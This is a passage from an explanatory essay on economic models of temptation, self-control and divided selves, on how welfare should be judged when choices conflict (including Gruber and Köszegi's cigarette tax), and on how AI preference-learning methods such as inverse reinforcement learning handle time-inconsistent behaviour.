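Set betweenness fails, for example, for a dieter who doesn't know what she will crave. Suppose that she craves cake on half of all days and crisps on the other half, and that resisting a craving reduces a menu's worth to her by 2. Salad is worth 4, as before. A menu of salad and cake is worth 3 on average, because she has a craving to resist only half the time, and the same is true of a menu of salad and crisps. With all three on the menu, she has a craving to resist every day, so the menu is worth 2, less than either of the smaller menus. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2009) give an example of this form in *Temptation-Driven Preferences*, where they ask what behaviour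 temptation could explain in an otherwise standard person.

Guilt is another exception, since someone might rank a menu with both options below a menu with only cake because eating cake feels worse when she could have had salad. Set betweenness also excludes a person who wants both options available because she isn't sure what she will feel like eating. Gul and Pesendorfer mention several such complications and leave them out so that any departure from standard behaviour in their model comes from temptation alone. That makes the model easy to interpret, but many people who are tempted will also feel uncertain or guilty.

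### A planner and a doer behind the same formula

Bénabou and Pycia (2002), in *Dynamic inconsistency and self-control*, noticed that Gul and Pesendorfer still need two rankings to describe the woman's choice at lunch. She chooses by u + v, but v describes what she is tempted to choose and suffers from refusing. Gul and Pesendorfer's model therefore replaces the conflict between morning and noon with one at noon.

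They make that conflict explicit. A doer cares only about v, while a planner cares about u + v, so the planner is also tempted by the cake but considers what is good for her too. They compare the two to interest groups lobbying a government. Each exerts effort and wins with a probability equal to its share of the total effort.

In the first version of the salad example, the doer gains 2 if cake wins, since v is 2 for cake and 0 for salad. The planner gains only 1 if salad wins, since its totals are 4 for salad and 3 for cake. When each chooses its best effort given the other's, the doer's effort is about 0.44 and the planner's is about 0.22, so the doer wins two times in three.

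In the morning, the woman judges the menu by what she will probably eat, using u:

⅓ × 4 + ⅔ × 1 = 2.

Gul and Pesendorfer's formula gives the same value. Bénabou and Pycia prove that the two values agree for every menu, so the same morning ranking fits both a unified person who always resists, at a utility loss of 2, and a divided person who has no such loss but usually gives in. If v(cake) is 4, even the planner prefers cake, and the two accounts also predict the same choice at lunch.

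The proof leaves the effort that the planner and doer spend at lunchtime out of the woman's morning ranking of menus. If she counted that effort as a loss, the menu with both options would be worth less than 2 and the match would fail. Bénabou and Pycia justify leaving it out by assuming that in the morning she cares only about what she will eat and its long-run consequences. Their planner and doer also compete for control, whereas in Shefrin and Thaler's equations the planner reduces the doer's pleasure through guilt, without a contest. Their proof covers only two periods, though they conjecture that it extends to longer horizons.

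### A dual self that reduces to one agent

In *A Dual Self Model of Impulse Control*, Fudenberg and Levine (2006) start instead with two kinds of self and reach a similar result. One long-run self lives through the whole problem, and a new short-run self appears in each period. Both enjoy the same things today, but the short-run self ignores the future, while the long-run self adds up the enjoyment of all the short-run selves, discounted at a constant rate.

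Each period has two steps. The long-run self first chooses how much self-control to exert, which changes what the short-run self wants but lowers the utility of both. The short-run self then acts. Because the long-run self knows how the short-run self will respond, it can in effect choose any action, provided it pays for the least self-control that will bring that action about. Fudenberg and Levine prove that the outcomes of this game are the same as the choices of a single agent who maximises

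enjoyment today − cost of self-control + discounted future enjoyment.

The proof assumes that self-control is costly, that enough of it can produce any action, that utility has no sudden jumps, and that when the short-run self is indifferent between actions, the long-run self can choose one at almost no cost.

In the simplest version, the cost is γ (gamma) times the enjoyment that the short-run self gives up. Suppose salad brings no enjoyment at lunch but later benefits worth 4, while cake brings enjoyment worth 2 at lunch and harm worth 1 later. When both are on the menu, choosing cake is worth 2 − 1 = 1. If γ is 1, choosing salad is worth 4 − 2 = 2, so she takes the salad. If γ is 2, salad is worth 4 − 4 = 0, so she takes the cake. These values and choices match those in Gul and Pesendorfer's two cases, with v equal to γ times the enjoyment at lunch.

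The same model can describe saving. With logarithmic utility and no income except the return on savings, the best plan is to save a constant share of wealth each period,

δ / [1 + γ(1 − δ)],

where δ is the discount factor. If δ is 0.9 and self-control costs nothing, she saves 90 per cent of her wealth each period. If γ is 1, she saves about 82 per cent. She carries out this plan every time, without a broken resolution, so the model explains low saving more easily than it explains surprise at one's own low saving.

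Fudenberg and Levine also let her decide at a bank, where she has nothing to buy, how much cash to carry. The short-run self is indifferent there, so self-control takes almost no effort. She takes out exactly what she wants to spend later at a nightclub and needs no willpower once she arrives. But if she unexpectedly receives a small sum in cash at the nightclub, she spends all of it, whereas she would save most of it if it arrived in her bank account. Shefrin and Thaler had used mental accounts to describe similar behaviour.

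The dual-self model helps with a puzzle about risk that the economist Matthew Rabin posed. Many people refuse an even chance of losing $100 or winning $105. Under standard theory, someone who refuses this bet at every level of wealth below $350,000 must also refuse, when she has $340,000, an even chance of losing $4,000 or winning $635,670. Hardly anybody would refuse that second bet. In the dual-self model, she judges the small bet against her pocket cash, because she would spend the winnings that night, and the large bet against her whole wealth. With logarithmic utility, she refuses the small bet if she is carrying less than $2,100 and accepts the large one if her wealth is more than about $4,026.

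This impressive result isn't evidence of two selves. Fudenberg and Levine acknowledge that ordinary present bias, combined with the same bank, predicts the same response to unexpected cash. The predictions match when β equals 1/(1 + γ), so a γ of two thirds leads to the same spending from a windfall as the β of 0.6 in the first section's example.

### Costs that rise

The single-agent and two-self models match most closely when self-control reduces utility in proportion to the enjoyment given up. Fudenberg and Levine doubt that the relationship is always proportional. They cite experiments in which people who had to keep something in mind found a tempting dessert harder to resist, and they suggest that self-control is a limited resource and that using more of it reduces utility at an increasing rate.

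A rising cost of self-control changes what people choose as well as how they feel about it. Suppose the cost is the square of the enjoyment given up, and the example also includes frozen yogurt, with an enjoyment of 1 at lunch and an overall worth of 2.5. If the menu has only salad and yogurt, she chooses salad, which is worth 4 − 1 = 3, over yogurt, which is worth 2.5. If cake is added, she switches to yogurt, even though she doesn't eat the cake. Salad is then worth only 4 − 4 = 0, while yogurt is worth 2.5 − 1 = 1.5 and cake is worth 1.

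In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, adding cake to the menu can't make a person switch from salad to yogurt, because it lowers the value of choosing either one by the same amount. Fudenberg and Levine's more general model still satisfies set betweenness but violates independence. If people do compromise by switching to yogurt, the evidence favours this model over Gul and Pesendorfer's 2001 formula.

That is not evidence for two selves. Noor and Takeoka (2009), in *Uphill Self-Control*, extend Gul and Pesendorfer's theory to a single person whose marginal cost of resisting temptation rises, and they too keep set betweenness and give up independence. The dispute is then about the shape of the cost curve, and a rising marginal cost is consistent with either one self or two.

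If each short-run self lives for one period, it is also unclear how long a period is. Fudenberg and Levine (2012), in *Timing and Self-Control*, found that the standard dual-self model is too sensitive to the timing of decisions. Its predictions can change when the modeller adds periods in which nobody does anything. The problem disappears if the short-run self cares somewhat about the near future. This repair is sensible, but it means that a modeller chose the selves' time horizon to fix the predictions. If the selves were separate things in the mind, one would expect to discover how long they lasted. In their 2006 article, Fudenberg and Levine had already called the language of selves "suggestive" and said that the model could equally describe one self with two interacting subsystems.

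The equivalences establish that we can't tell how many selves a person has from her ranking of menus alone. Someone who pays to keep cake out of the house may or may not have a doer, and the same is true of someone with perfectly stable preferences. But the proofs don't imply that every divided-self theory is just a unified theory in different words. Bénabou and Pycia's divided woman eats cake two days in three, while Gul and Pesendorfer's unified woman never does. We can tell the two apart if we see both the menu each woman wanted and the lunch she ate.

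### A story that people would pay not to read

A person who wants a smaller menu usually gets it, so we never learn what she would have chosen from the larger one. Toussaert (2018), in *Eliciting temptation and self-control through menu choices*, solved this problem by giving many people the larger menu after they had said they didn't want it.

She recruited 120 people at New York University. Each wrote down an incredible or strange thing that had happened to them, and an assistant picked the most entertaining story. Participants then had the dull task of watching a four-digit number that changed every second for up to an hour. Five prompts asked for the latest number, and each correct answer earned $2. Anyone who read the winning story during the task would be paid for only four of the five prompts.

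Before the task, participants ranked three menus: no access to the story, certain access, and a free choice. Whatever their ranking, they had at least a 50% chance of getting the free choice. Ranking either of the other menus higher made that menu more likely.

Of the 120 people, 43 ranked no access first, free choice second and certain access last. Someone who expects to resist temptation, but with effort, would choose this ranking. Only three gave the ranking that standard present bias predicts for someone who knows she will give in, with free choice no better than certain access. When Toussaert also considered how much money participants would give up, or how many extra minutes they would work, to move up their ranking, the group of 43 shrank to 28, but the group of three didn't grow.

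Twenty-seven of the 43 ended up with a free choice, and one of them read the story. Of the other 60 people with a free choice, 15 read it. The 43 had also predicted their behaviour well. When Toussaert asked them what someone with the same ranking would do, only one guessed that the person would read the story.

These results count against Bénabou and Pycia's lobbying contest, at least in this setting. In their account, the amount a person would pay to remove a temptation reflects her chance of giving in. On average, the 43 would pay about 14 cents to replace free choice with no access, and 31 cents to replace certain access with free choice. If free choice were bad only because they might give in, these figures would imply a chance of 14 in 45, or about 31 per cent, and eight of the 27 should have read the story. Only one did. The calculation is rough because Toussaert converted minutes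 into money and capped offers at 50 cents, and because averages can conceal differences between people. Still, the error would have to be large to explain the gap.

Toussaert found other signs that resisting was itself a burden. Among the 43, those interested in the story would pay 20 cents on average to remove it, compared with 7 cents for the rest. People who thought they might give in would not pay more than people confident they would resist. Of the participants with a free choice, 32 per cent answered all five prompts correctly, compared with 52 per cent of those with no access. After she adjusted for the preferences that had affected which menu people received, the gap was similar but only marginally significant, and she warns that the experiment was too small to measure it well.

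It is less clear why the option to read the story was a burden. A participant might have struggled against a wish to read it, or she might have found a box on her screen distracting. Stigler and Becker could say that the box made attention more expensive to produce, and that a sensible worker with fixed tastes would pay to have it removed. Toussaert has evidence that the loss in performance came mainly from people whose plans conflicted with reading. This favours a struggle, but the groups are small.

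Toussaert also cautions that the setting may have made resistance unusually easy. Participants planned and acted within two hours, the task was absorbing, and nothing else competed for their attention. In Read and van Leeuwen's experiment, participants planned their snack a week ahead, and most of those who had planned to eat fruit did not. It may be common both for people to resist temptation with effort and for them to give in, in different circumstances.

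Raio and Glimcher (2021) have since used payments to avoid temptation to measure the cost of self-control in five studies. The cost appeared to depend on incentives, on exposure to stress and on how much the strength of the temptation varied. This makes it look more like a real quantity and less like a number economists invented to fit a ranking, but it doesn't show whether one self or two bears the cost. Fudenberg and Levine's two selves and Gul and Pesendorfer's one person can both resist temptation every time at a cost, so Toussaert's 27 participants fit both models.

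### Bargaining without a planner

George Ainslie, the psychologist who proposed private side bets, has a different objection to the planner. A theory that gives a person a planner that wants what is best for her whole life still has to explain how the planner can overcome urges that are stronger at the time. In his account, a person has no planner, only motives that grow and fade as rewards come closer, and each motive has to contend with those that will be dominant later.

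Ainslie, in *"Eyes Open" Self-Control*, treats impulsiveness and time inconsistency as synonyms. He writes that conflicting motives tend to "coalesce" into the two interests that Thaler and Shefrin called planner and doer. On this reading, the planner is a name for whatever motives happen to agree about the long run.

Suppose, as in hyperbolic discounting, that a person values a reward at its size divided by one plus the number of days until it arrives. Faced with the first section's choice between 10 units of enjoyment and 15 a day later, the person plans to wait for the 15 when the 10 is two days away, but takes the 10 once it is available.

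Now suppose she will face this choice ten times, once every two days, and believes that whatever she does today she will do every time. Always taking the 10 is worth 21.3 to her today, and always waiting is worth 22.0, so she waits. The immediate 10 is still worth more to her on its own, and she holds back only because she would lose the later rewards.

She would do better still to take the 10 today and wait on the other nine occasions, which is worth 24.5. But she will find the same exception just as attractive in two days. Ainslie compares her successive motives to parties in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating once but everyone loses if cheating spreads. Cooperating here means waiting, and she keeps doing it as long as she expects one lapse to set off others. This explains why people look for exceptions that won't count as precedents, such as a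 birthday, and why "no cigarettes" is an easier rule to keep than "fewer cigarettes". Shefrin and Thaler borrowed the side bet from Ainslie, but in their model a planner makes it.

The weak point is the belief that today's choice decides the later ones. If she remembers that she can choose again in two days, one lapse seems harmless. Ainslie answers that she has little except her past behavior from which to predict what she will do, so a lapse makes her less confident that she will hold out next time, and she then has less to lose by giving in. The belief can therefore make itself true. But so can the belief that she always gives in, and we can't tell from the account which of the two a particular person will start with.

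One could test it by asking some people to choose once for a whole series of rewards and others to choose one reward at a time. People with hyperbolic discounting should be more patient when they choose for the series, while steady discounters should choose the same way in both groups. However, greater patience wouldn't prove that nobody has a planner. The present-biased weights of 1, 0.6 and 0.6 also produce it, because a single choice is between 10 and 9, but two together are between 16 and 18. A planner might well use such a series to control a doer, too.

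### Looking for the selves in the brain

Brain scans offer another kind of evidence if behaviour can't settle how many selves there are. In 2004 Samuel McClure, David Laibson, George Loewenstein and Jonathan Cohen scanned people's brains while they chose between a smaller gift certificate sooner and a larger one later. Areas linked to the brain's dopamine system, including the ventral striatum, were more active when one of the certificates was available that day. Parts of the prefrontal and parietal cortex were active whatever the delay. McClure and his colleagues proposed that the first group gives immediate rewards extra weight and the second evaluates rewards more patiently. Fudenberg and Levine cited this as support for their two kinds of self, though they called the fit between their model and the brain crude.

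Joseph Kable and Paul Glimcher disputed this interpretation in 2007. They offered people $20 immediately or a larger sum after a delay of up to six months, and used their choices to estimate how much each person valued a delayed sum. Activity in the ventral striatum and in two other areas that McClure's group had linked to impatience rose and fell with that estimate. These areas seemed to track how much the person valued a reward, whenever it was due. If they served an impulsive doer, they should have responded little to money that was months away.

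This also suggests that the areas in the earlier study may only track value, and were more active when an immediate reward was on offer because people usually value a reward more if they can have it today. Kable and Glimcher's explanation is simpler and fits both sets of results. However, both studies scanned fewer than twenty people and used money or gift certificates, which subjects could not consume in the scanner. Augenblick and colleagues' subjects were present-biased about work but hardly at all about money, so imaging studies that use money may miss much of the conflict they are meant to detect.

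Neither result could show whether the selves are real. If McClure and his colleagues were right, two systems would contribute to a choice, but that wouldn't make them two selves. Different parts of the brain process colour and motion, and nobody infers two selves from that. If Kable and Glimcher were right, the brain would bring its evaluations together in one place, but a planner and a doer might still have competed to influence those evaluations.

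Better evidence would come from changing one part of the conflict without changing the other. If keeping a long number in mind made people eat more cake at lunch but had no effect on what they ordered for next week, that would suggest that u and v have separate causes. This result still wouldn't require two selves, since Gul and Pesendorfer's single person has both functions.

The word "self" seems useful only if each side responds to what the other is trying to do, as in Bénabou and Pycia's contest. Suppose the woman learns that salad is healthier than she thought, and its u rises from 4 to 5. The planner now has more to gain and puts in more effort. The doer faces a stronger opponent, so its effort also rises, from about 0.44 to 0.5, although the cake is no more tempting than before. In the one-person formula, the pull of the cake stays at 2. To tell the two models apart, a researcher would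 need a measure of the pull that doesn't depend on what the woman finally eats, and neither imaging study tried to find one.

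## Which preferences should count when a person's choices conflict?

Suppose two men can each smoke a cigarette today that gives enjoyment worth 3 now and does harm worth 4 a year later. The first man discounts steadily, multiplying by 0.6 for each year of delay. The second multiplies everything after today by 0.6, however long the delay (a β of 0.6 with no other discounting). Both count the harm as 2.4, so both smoke. They differ only about a cigarette they could have next year. Today, both value its enjoyment at 1.8, but the first man would want it because he values the harm at 1.44, while the second would refuse it because he values the harm at 2.4.

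If somebody takes the cigarettes away, the first man is worse off by his own judgement at any date. Stigler and Becker described someone like him when they wrote that a heroin user who foresees the consequences loses if others stop him. The user knew what the drug would do and could have abstained, so he must have thought it worth the harm. The second man also loses by today's judgement, but a year ago he would have welcomed the ban. Under the self-control account, he may gain from a rule against something he chose knowing the consequences.

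The difference affects how much a government should tax cigarettes. Gruber and Köszegi point out that under Becker and Murphy's theory, the tax should cover only the harm smokers do to other people. The Congressional Research Service put that harm at about 33 cents a pack, leaving out second-hand smoke and the long-run costs of low birth weight. If smokers resemble the second man, the tax could also cover the harm they do to themselves against their own long-run wishes, which economists call an internality.

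### The case for the planner

A commitment shows only what a person wanted on the day she made it, even if she seems to take the planner's side by locking up her savings or staking money on quitting smoking. The present-biased person in the first section would give something up on day 0 to lock herself into waiting, but on day 1 she would give up as much as 1 of the 10 units to get out of the commitment.

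Regret is weaker evidence of conflicting preferences than it looks, because the enjoyment is over by the time the harm arrives. Even a smoker with consistent preferences may then wish he hadn't smoked, just as a man with a hangover can regret a party that he would attend again.

A better argument is that a person holds the impatient ranking only when the reward is immediate. The second man wants to smoke today, but a year ago he would have chosen not to smoke today, and he would now choose not to smoke next year. Gruber and Köszegi therefore judge welfare by a smoker's long-run preferences, which leave out β. They note that a smoker would use those preferences herself if she voted today on a tax that started tomorrow.

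They also show that a small tax can be justified without siding with the planner. Smoking slightly less today hardly hurts a smoker's current self, because she was nearly indifferent about her last puff. The tax also makes her later selves smoke less, as her current self wanted, and leaves them with less damage from earlier smoking, so every self gains. This requires her to have some smoking years ahead of her, since someone in her last month has no later selves to restrain.

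### A planner can be wrong

Shefrin and Thaler assume the planner's authority rather than deriving it from their model, and their equations allow a very harsh planner. In the earlier example, a person divides 100 between two periods. If the planner gives the first doer's enjoyment a tenth of the weight it gives the second's, and a binding rule is costless, she would spend about 1 in the first period and 99 in the second. In the model, this is the best she could do, though most people would think she had spent far too little when she was young.

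One could require the planner to weight all periods equally, or to discount them at a constant rate, as Gruber and Köszegi do. Either rule excludes this miser, but choosing one is a moral judgement about how to treat the parts of a life, and we can't infer it from her choices.

Plans can also depend on things that shouldn't matter. Read and van Leeuwen's office workers ordered differently depending on whether they had just eaten. If the planner is whoever places the order, then the planner's preferences change with hunger.

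### Is there a true preference underneath?

Thaler later worked with the legal scholar Cass Sunstein on policies meant to make people better off "as judged by themselves". When a person's choices conflict, Thaler and Sunstein ask what that person would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that this test assumes a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell.

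They accept that some choices are plainly mistakes, as when some energy customers pay more than they need to for the same product because the tariffs are complicated. Those tariffs can be ranked objectively by price, but many choices have no such ranking. In one experiment, students who had received a coffee mug typically wanted $7.12 to give it up, while students choosing between a mug and money typically valued it at $3.12. The gap looks irrational, but we can't tell from it which valuation is too high or too low.

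Infante and colleagues imagine Joe, who takes whichever of cream cake or fruit is at the front of a cafeteria counter. They give him Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. He now knows exactly what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. But those facts may not settle how much enjoyment a given amount of health is worth. If they don't, he has no overall preference, and he makes no error of reasoning when he follows his inclination to take what is in front. If we insisted that a rational person must rank everything, he would have to invent part of his ranking, and we would learn nothing from it about what the ordinary Joe wants.

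The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes gaps in a person's preference ranking that reflection can fill in only one way from gaps that it can fill in several ways or not at all. A person may be unable to say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda. Looking for a true preference makes sense only for the first kind of gap.

Infante and colleagues also discuss the statistician Leonard Savage, who found that his own preferences violated his theory of rational choice. He preferred a certain $500,000 to a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of $2.5 million, an 89 per cent chance of $500,000 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. He also preferred a 10 per cent chance of $2.5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $500,000. His theory allowed either preference but not both. After redescribing the gambles as draws from a hundred lottery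 tickets, he reversed the second preference. Infante and colleagues see nothing wrong with that, but they see no reason to think it was the only correct way to resolve the conflict.

*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends the search for purified preferences by appealing to structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together rather than the mental process that produced them. An economist could then look for a coherent set of preferences without assuming that people have a perfect reasoner inside them. This answers the psychological objection to that assumption, but coherence alone can't settle the conflict, because a woman who plans to eat salad and then wants cake would become coherent by giving up either the plan or the desire.

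The critique is strongest for people like Joe, who isn't struggling with anything. Infante and colleagues concede that a two-system model may be reasonable for a drug user who repeatedly tries and fails to quit. He has told us which of his desires he wants to control, so nobody has to guess what a perfect reasoner would choose. But most people who make inconsistent choices are not in his position, and the gym contracts showed that even a signed commitment can mislead.

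As an alternative, Infante and colleagues suggest that economists could reconcile inconsistent preferences for practical purposes without claiming to have discovered what anyone really wants. A doctor deciding for an unconscious patient might reconcile the patient's conflicting answers to an old survey in this way. Infante and colleagues also mention Sugden's proposal to judge policies by the opportunities they give people. Locked savings accounts are awkward for that proposal because being able to open one is an opportunity, but opening one takes away other opportunities.

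### A tax on harm to oneself

Gruber and Köszegi calculated how large a cigarette tax should be if smokers' long-run preferences are the standard. They valued a life at $6.4 million, the middle of a range from earlier research, and estimated that an extra year at the end of a smoker's life was worth $99,110. Smokers die 6.1 years early on average, so the lost years are worth $30.45 per pack smoked. That is about a hundred times the usual estimates of the harm to other people, even though it leaves out coughing and illness.

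They assumed a monthly β of 0.9 and no other discounting, so a smoker disregards a tenth of the harm, or about $3.05 a pack. The best tax is lower than that:

tax = (1 − β) · H · [1 − (1 − d)(1 + λ)] / [1 − (1 − d)(1 + (1 − β)λ)].

H is the $30.45, d is the share of the stock of past smoking that wears off each month, and λ (lambda) is how much an extra unit of that stock raises the month's smoking. If d is 0.6 and λ is 0.7, the fraction is 0.56 and the tax is $1.70. The fraction is below one because Gruber and Köszegi assume a sophisticated smoker, who knows that smoking now will make her smoke more later and so already holds back somewhat.

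They couldn't measure d and λ directly, but they could see how quickly smoking settled down after a tax rise. In their data, smoking changed only about 0.126 times as much between months 7 and 13 as it did between months 1 and 7. The model predicts that this ratio equals [(1 − d)(1 + λ)]⁶.

| d | λ | Best tax per pack | Predicted ratio (0.126 in the data) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9 | $0.33 | 0.74 |
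| 0.5 | 0.7 | $0.98 | 0.38 |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | $1.30 | 0.19 |
| 0.6 | 0.7 | $1.70 | 0.10 |

Gruber and Köszegi concluded that cigarettes should be taxed at least about $1 a pack for the harm smokers do to themselves. American cigarette taxes then averaged 65 cents a pack. The tax should be higher for naive smokers, who also misjudge how much they will smoke. It would be somewhat lower if it were based on the smoker's preferences on the day the tax begins, including her present bias.

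The result depends heavily on β. With d at 0.6 and λ at 0.7, the formula gives 83 cents if β is 0.95 and zero if β is 1. Gruber and Köszegi call their assumption modest, since psychologists usually find more impatience than this over a month, but they acknowledge that they haven't proved that smokers are time-inconsistent.

They also treat all smokers as alike, but a real tax would fall on consistent smokers too. Suppose the government imposes a $1 tax and returns the revenue to smokers, and one month's smoking has no effect on the next. The packs that people give up were worth up to $1 more to them than the untaxed price, or about 50 cents on average. Every smoker loses that 50 cents on each pack given up, but a present-biased smoker also avoids $3.05 of harm that she had been disregarding. The gains exceed the losses if present-biased smokers account for more than about a sixth of the packs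 given up. That makes the tax easier to defend when nobody knows how common present bias is, though it still imposes some loss on consistent smokers, who had no problem to correct.

*Cigarette Taxes with Endogenous Addictiveness* points out that sophisticated smokers would not need such a tax if they could restrict their own future access to cigarettes. Gruber and Köszegi doubt that the market can provide such restrictions. If one firm sold an injection that made smoking painful, another would profit by selling an antidote, and a contract not to smoke is hard to enforce because smoking is hard to prove in court. The Philippine smoking trial avoided the problem of proof, but most smokers who were offered a contract declined it.

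### Counting only unambiguous choices

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) try to judge welfare from choices alone, without deciding which self is right. Roughly, they rank x above y for a person only if she never chooses y when x is available. They show that, under weak assumptions, this ranking contains no cycles. They also show that any standard that ranks more pairs of options will sometimes contradict the person's choices.

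One rule ranks an option above another only when a person never chooses the second if the first is available. Suppose a woman orders salad instead of cake in the morning, but takes the cake when both are in front of her at noon. She has chosen each over the other, so the rule doesn't rank them. If she never takes a stale sandwich when salad or cake is available, the rule ranks both above the sandwich. An economist using this rule could therefore say that the sandwich would make her worse off than either, but not whether removing the cake would make her better off.

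In the first section's example, with a β of 0.6, the person always takes the 10 units on day 1 if the reward on day 2 is below 10, and always waits if it is above 16.67. Between those values, she plans to wait but then takes the 10 units, so the rule gives no answer. A government considering a tax or a ban needs an answer in these cases, because they are the only ones in which present bias makes her break a plan.

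Bernheim and Rangel suggest leaving out choices they call suspect, meaning those made when something impaired the person's ability to pay attention, process information or do what she wanted. But at noon the woman saw both dishes and knew what they were. To call her choice suspect, an economist would have to say she failed to do what she wanted, which assumes she really wanted the salad. Someone else could call her morning order suspect because she had just eaten breakfast and couldn't imagine being hungry.

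The answer also depends on what counts as an option. Suppose the woman chooses a café each morning and always picks the one without cake. If the options are cafés, her choice is consistent, and removing the cake makes her better off. If the options are salad and cake, the rule doesn't determine whether removing the cake makes her better off. Gul and Pesendorfer's theory, in which she has preferences over menus, supports the first description. So whether she is modeled as one self or two can change the conclusion about her welfare, even when both models imply that she wants the same menu.

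### Wanting to want something else

The woman may also have an opinion about her taste for cake. In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt drew attention to desires about desires, such as a smoker's wish that he didn't want to smoke. In an unpublished draft, *Mistakes or Reflexive Preferences?*, Ferreira proposes using such attitudes to refine rankings like Bernheim and Rangel's. When a person's choices conflict, an economist could ask which of the preferences behind them the person identifies with.

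A woman who is careful with money at home and extravagant on holiday may endorse both ways of behaving, and if so, she has made no mistake. A smoker may endorse only his wish to stop. Counting the preferences a person endorses doesn't automatically favour the planner, because someone who always works late may wish she gave in more often to her desire to go home.

But preferences about preferences can be as harsh as any planner's rules. A woman whose parents taught her that dancing is sinful might love to dance and wish she didn't. It isn't obvious that her wish should count for more than her enjoyment. We could ask whether she endorses the wish, but then we could ask whether she endorses that answer, and so on without end. Her answers might also depend on whether she had just come home from a dance or from church. Saying that you would rather not want cigarettes is easy, so a smoker who stakes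 money on quitting gives better evidence of what he cares about.

### When tastes really change

In all these conflicts, a person can at least look at both sides from one point of view. The present-biased smoker uses the same rule every day, and a planner can compare his days by leaving out β. If tastes really change, there may be no such point of view.

The banker in the earlier example rates banking at 8 and teaching at 3. Suppose she adopts a teacher's worldview, now rates teaching at 9 and banking at 2, and changes jobs. The change is a loss of 5 by her old worldview and a gain of 7 by her new one. Her old 8 and new 9 come from different ways of judging a life, so comparing them doesn't show that she is slightly better off. The weights that Bernheim and his colleagues put on the two worldviews describe how she decides whether to switch. An outsider judging her welfare would still need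 a reason to adopt those weights.

Commitment and regret don't settle which of her preferences should count either. She might have paid to avoid the conversion when she was a banker, but she is glad of it now that she is a teacher. If her later approval were enough, anyone who could change people's tastes could justify doing so by making them approve of the result.

Sometimes a person's earlier and later selves agree about a change in her preferences. Someone who doesn't yet care for music may wish that she did, and be pleased later when she does. An economist could count such changes as improvements and leave the rest undecided, much as Bernheim and Rangel leave the choice between salad and cake undecided. Ferreira's question, whether a person identifies with a change in her preferences, also has a clear answer only if she would answer it the same way before and after the change.

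The fixed-taste account avoids the problem by using one utility function for a whole life, so that it can compare a woman's welfare at twenty and at forty. But as the example of the tea drinker showed, her choices at forty can't reveal whether she is better off than she was. If she looked ahead at twenty, her choices then would show only how she ranked the lives open to her at that age. At forty she may rank the same lives differently, but her choices can't reveal this because she can no longer go back and choose among them.

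## How should the preferences of people and artificial agents be modelled when choices change?

Recommender systems, the programs that pick which videos, songs and posts people see, rely mostly on what users click, watch and skip. Their engineers face the same problem as an economist with a shopping record, because the data don't show why someone's choices changed. But a recommender also uses what it infers from the data to pick what people see, which can affect what they choose next.

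Suppose a woman watched half an hour of short videos each evening in January and watches two hours in June. Stigler and Becker might say that she has learned which channels suit her, so an enjoyable evening now takes her less effort. Shefrin and Thaler might say that she plans every night to stop after half an hour and fails. Or she may care more about the videos than she used to. Her clicks are consistent with all three explanations, much as hours and prices alone couldn't separate a listener's skill from her fondness for music. But the explanations call for different responses. In the first case the service should carry on, in the second it should perhaps offer her a timer, and in the third somebody has to decide whether her January or her June preferences count.

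### Working backwards from behaviour

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to act in ways that earn a high total reward. Its designer supplies a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation. In inverse reinforcement learning, the program instead observes someone's behaviour and looks for a reward function that would make the behaviour sensible, so the reward function serves as a utility function.

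Nobody behaves perfectly, so the method has to allow for mistakes. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, explain that the most common approach makes the probability of choosing an option proportional to

exp(b · U),

where U is the option's expected utility and b measures how reliably the person picks the better option. (Researchers usually write β instead of b, but β already stands for present bias here.) If b is zero, she chooses at random. If b is 1 and two options are worth 2 and 1, she picks the better one 73 per cent of the time. She would do the same if b were 2 and the options were worth 1.5 and 1, so her choices reveal the gap in utility only to an observer who knows b.

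The formula models every bad choice as a random mistake. It poorly describes a smoker who lights up every day and wishes he didn't, because smoking that regularly looks just like a preference.

### Temptation on a map

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes a program that includes temptation among the possible explanations for a choice. Its example is a small map with a vegetarian cafe and two branches of a donut store. Alice takes the shortest path to the cafe, which passes the second branch, but she goes into the donut store and eats a donut. If she had wanted donuts all along, she could have gone to the first branch, which was slightly closer.

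Alice discounts hyperbolically, dividing the value of anything d steps away by 1 + kd. Suppose k is 1, a donut is worth 10, and from her starting point the first donut store is four steps away, the second five and the cafe seven. At the start, the first donut store is worth 10/5 = 2, so she sets off for the cafe only if it is worth more than 16, since 16/8 is also 2. At the door of the second store, the donut is worth 10, while the cafe, now two steps away, is worth a third of its value. She gives in only if the cafe is worth less than 30. An observer who knew how she discounts could infer from this walk that the cafe is worth between 16 and 30 to her, which is more than the donut she ate.

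Alice is naive in O'Donoghue and Rabin's sense. Beth has similar preferences but is sophisticated, so she takes a longer route that avoids the second store.

The program starts with equal odds across a range of utilities, beliefs, discount rates and levels of noise, and across consistent, naive and sophisticated walkers. It then calculates which combinations best explain the walk. In one test, a walker ate at the donut chain twice and at the cafe once, reaching the cafe by Beth's long route. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that the walker preferred the cafe. A version without time inconsistency inferred a preference for donuts and treated the cafe visit as noise.

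Evans and colleagues showed the same three walks to 50 people, and 54 per cent of them thought the walker preferred the cafe. The margin of error was 7 points, so they may have been guessing. A second experiment gives better support. When 120 people had first seen two walks that suggested a preference for the cafe, they rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the best explanation of an odd route. People who had seen no earlier walks, and who didn't know how well informed the walker was, more often thought he didn't know about the closer branch or liked the other one better. Their caution seems right, because a single odd walk is weak evidence of temptation unless something else shows what the walker usually wants. Both experiments also only compare the program with human judges, who could be wrong about the walker too.

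### Choices that change because someone is learning

A viewer may also change what she watches because she is still finding out what she likes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) models a learner who has a fixed reward function but has to discover it by trying things. This is close to Plott's idea that people discover their tastes with practice. In the model, an observer sees the learner's choices but not her rewards.

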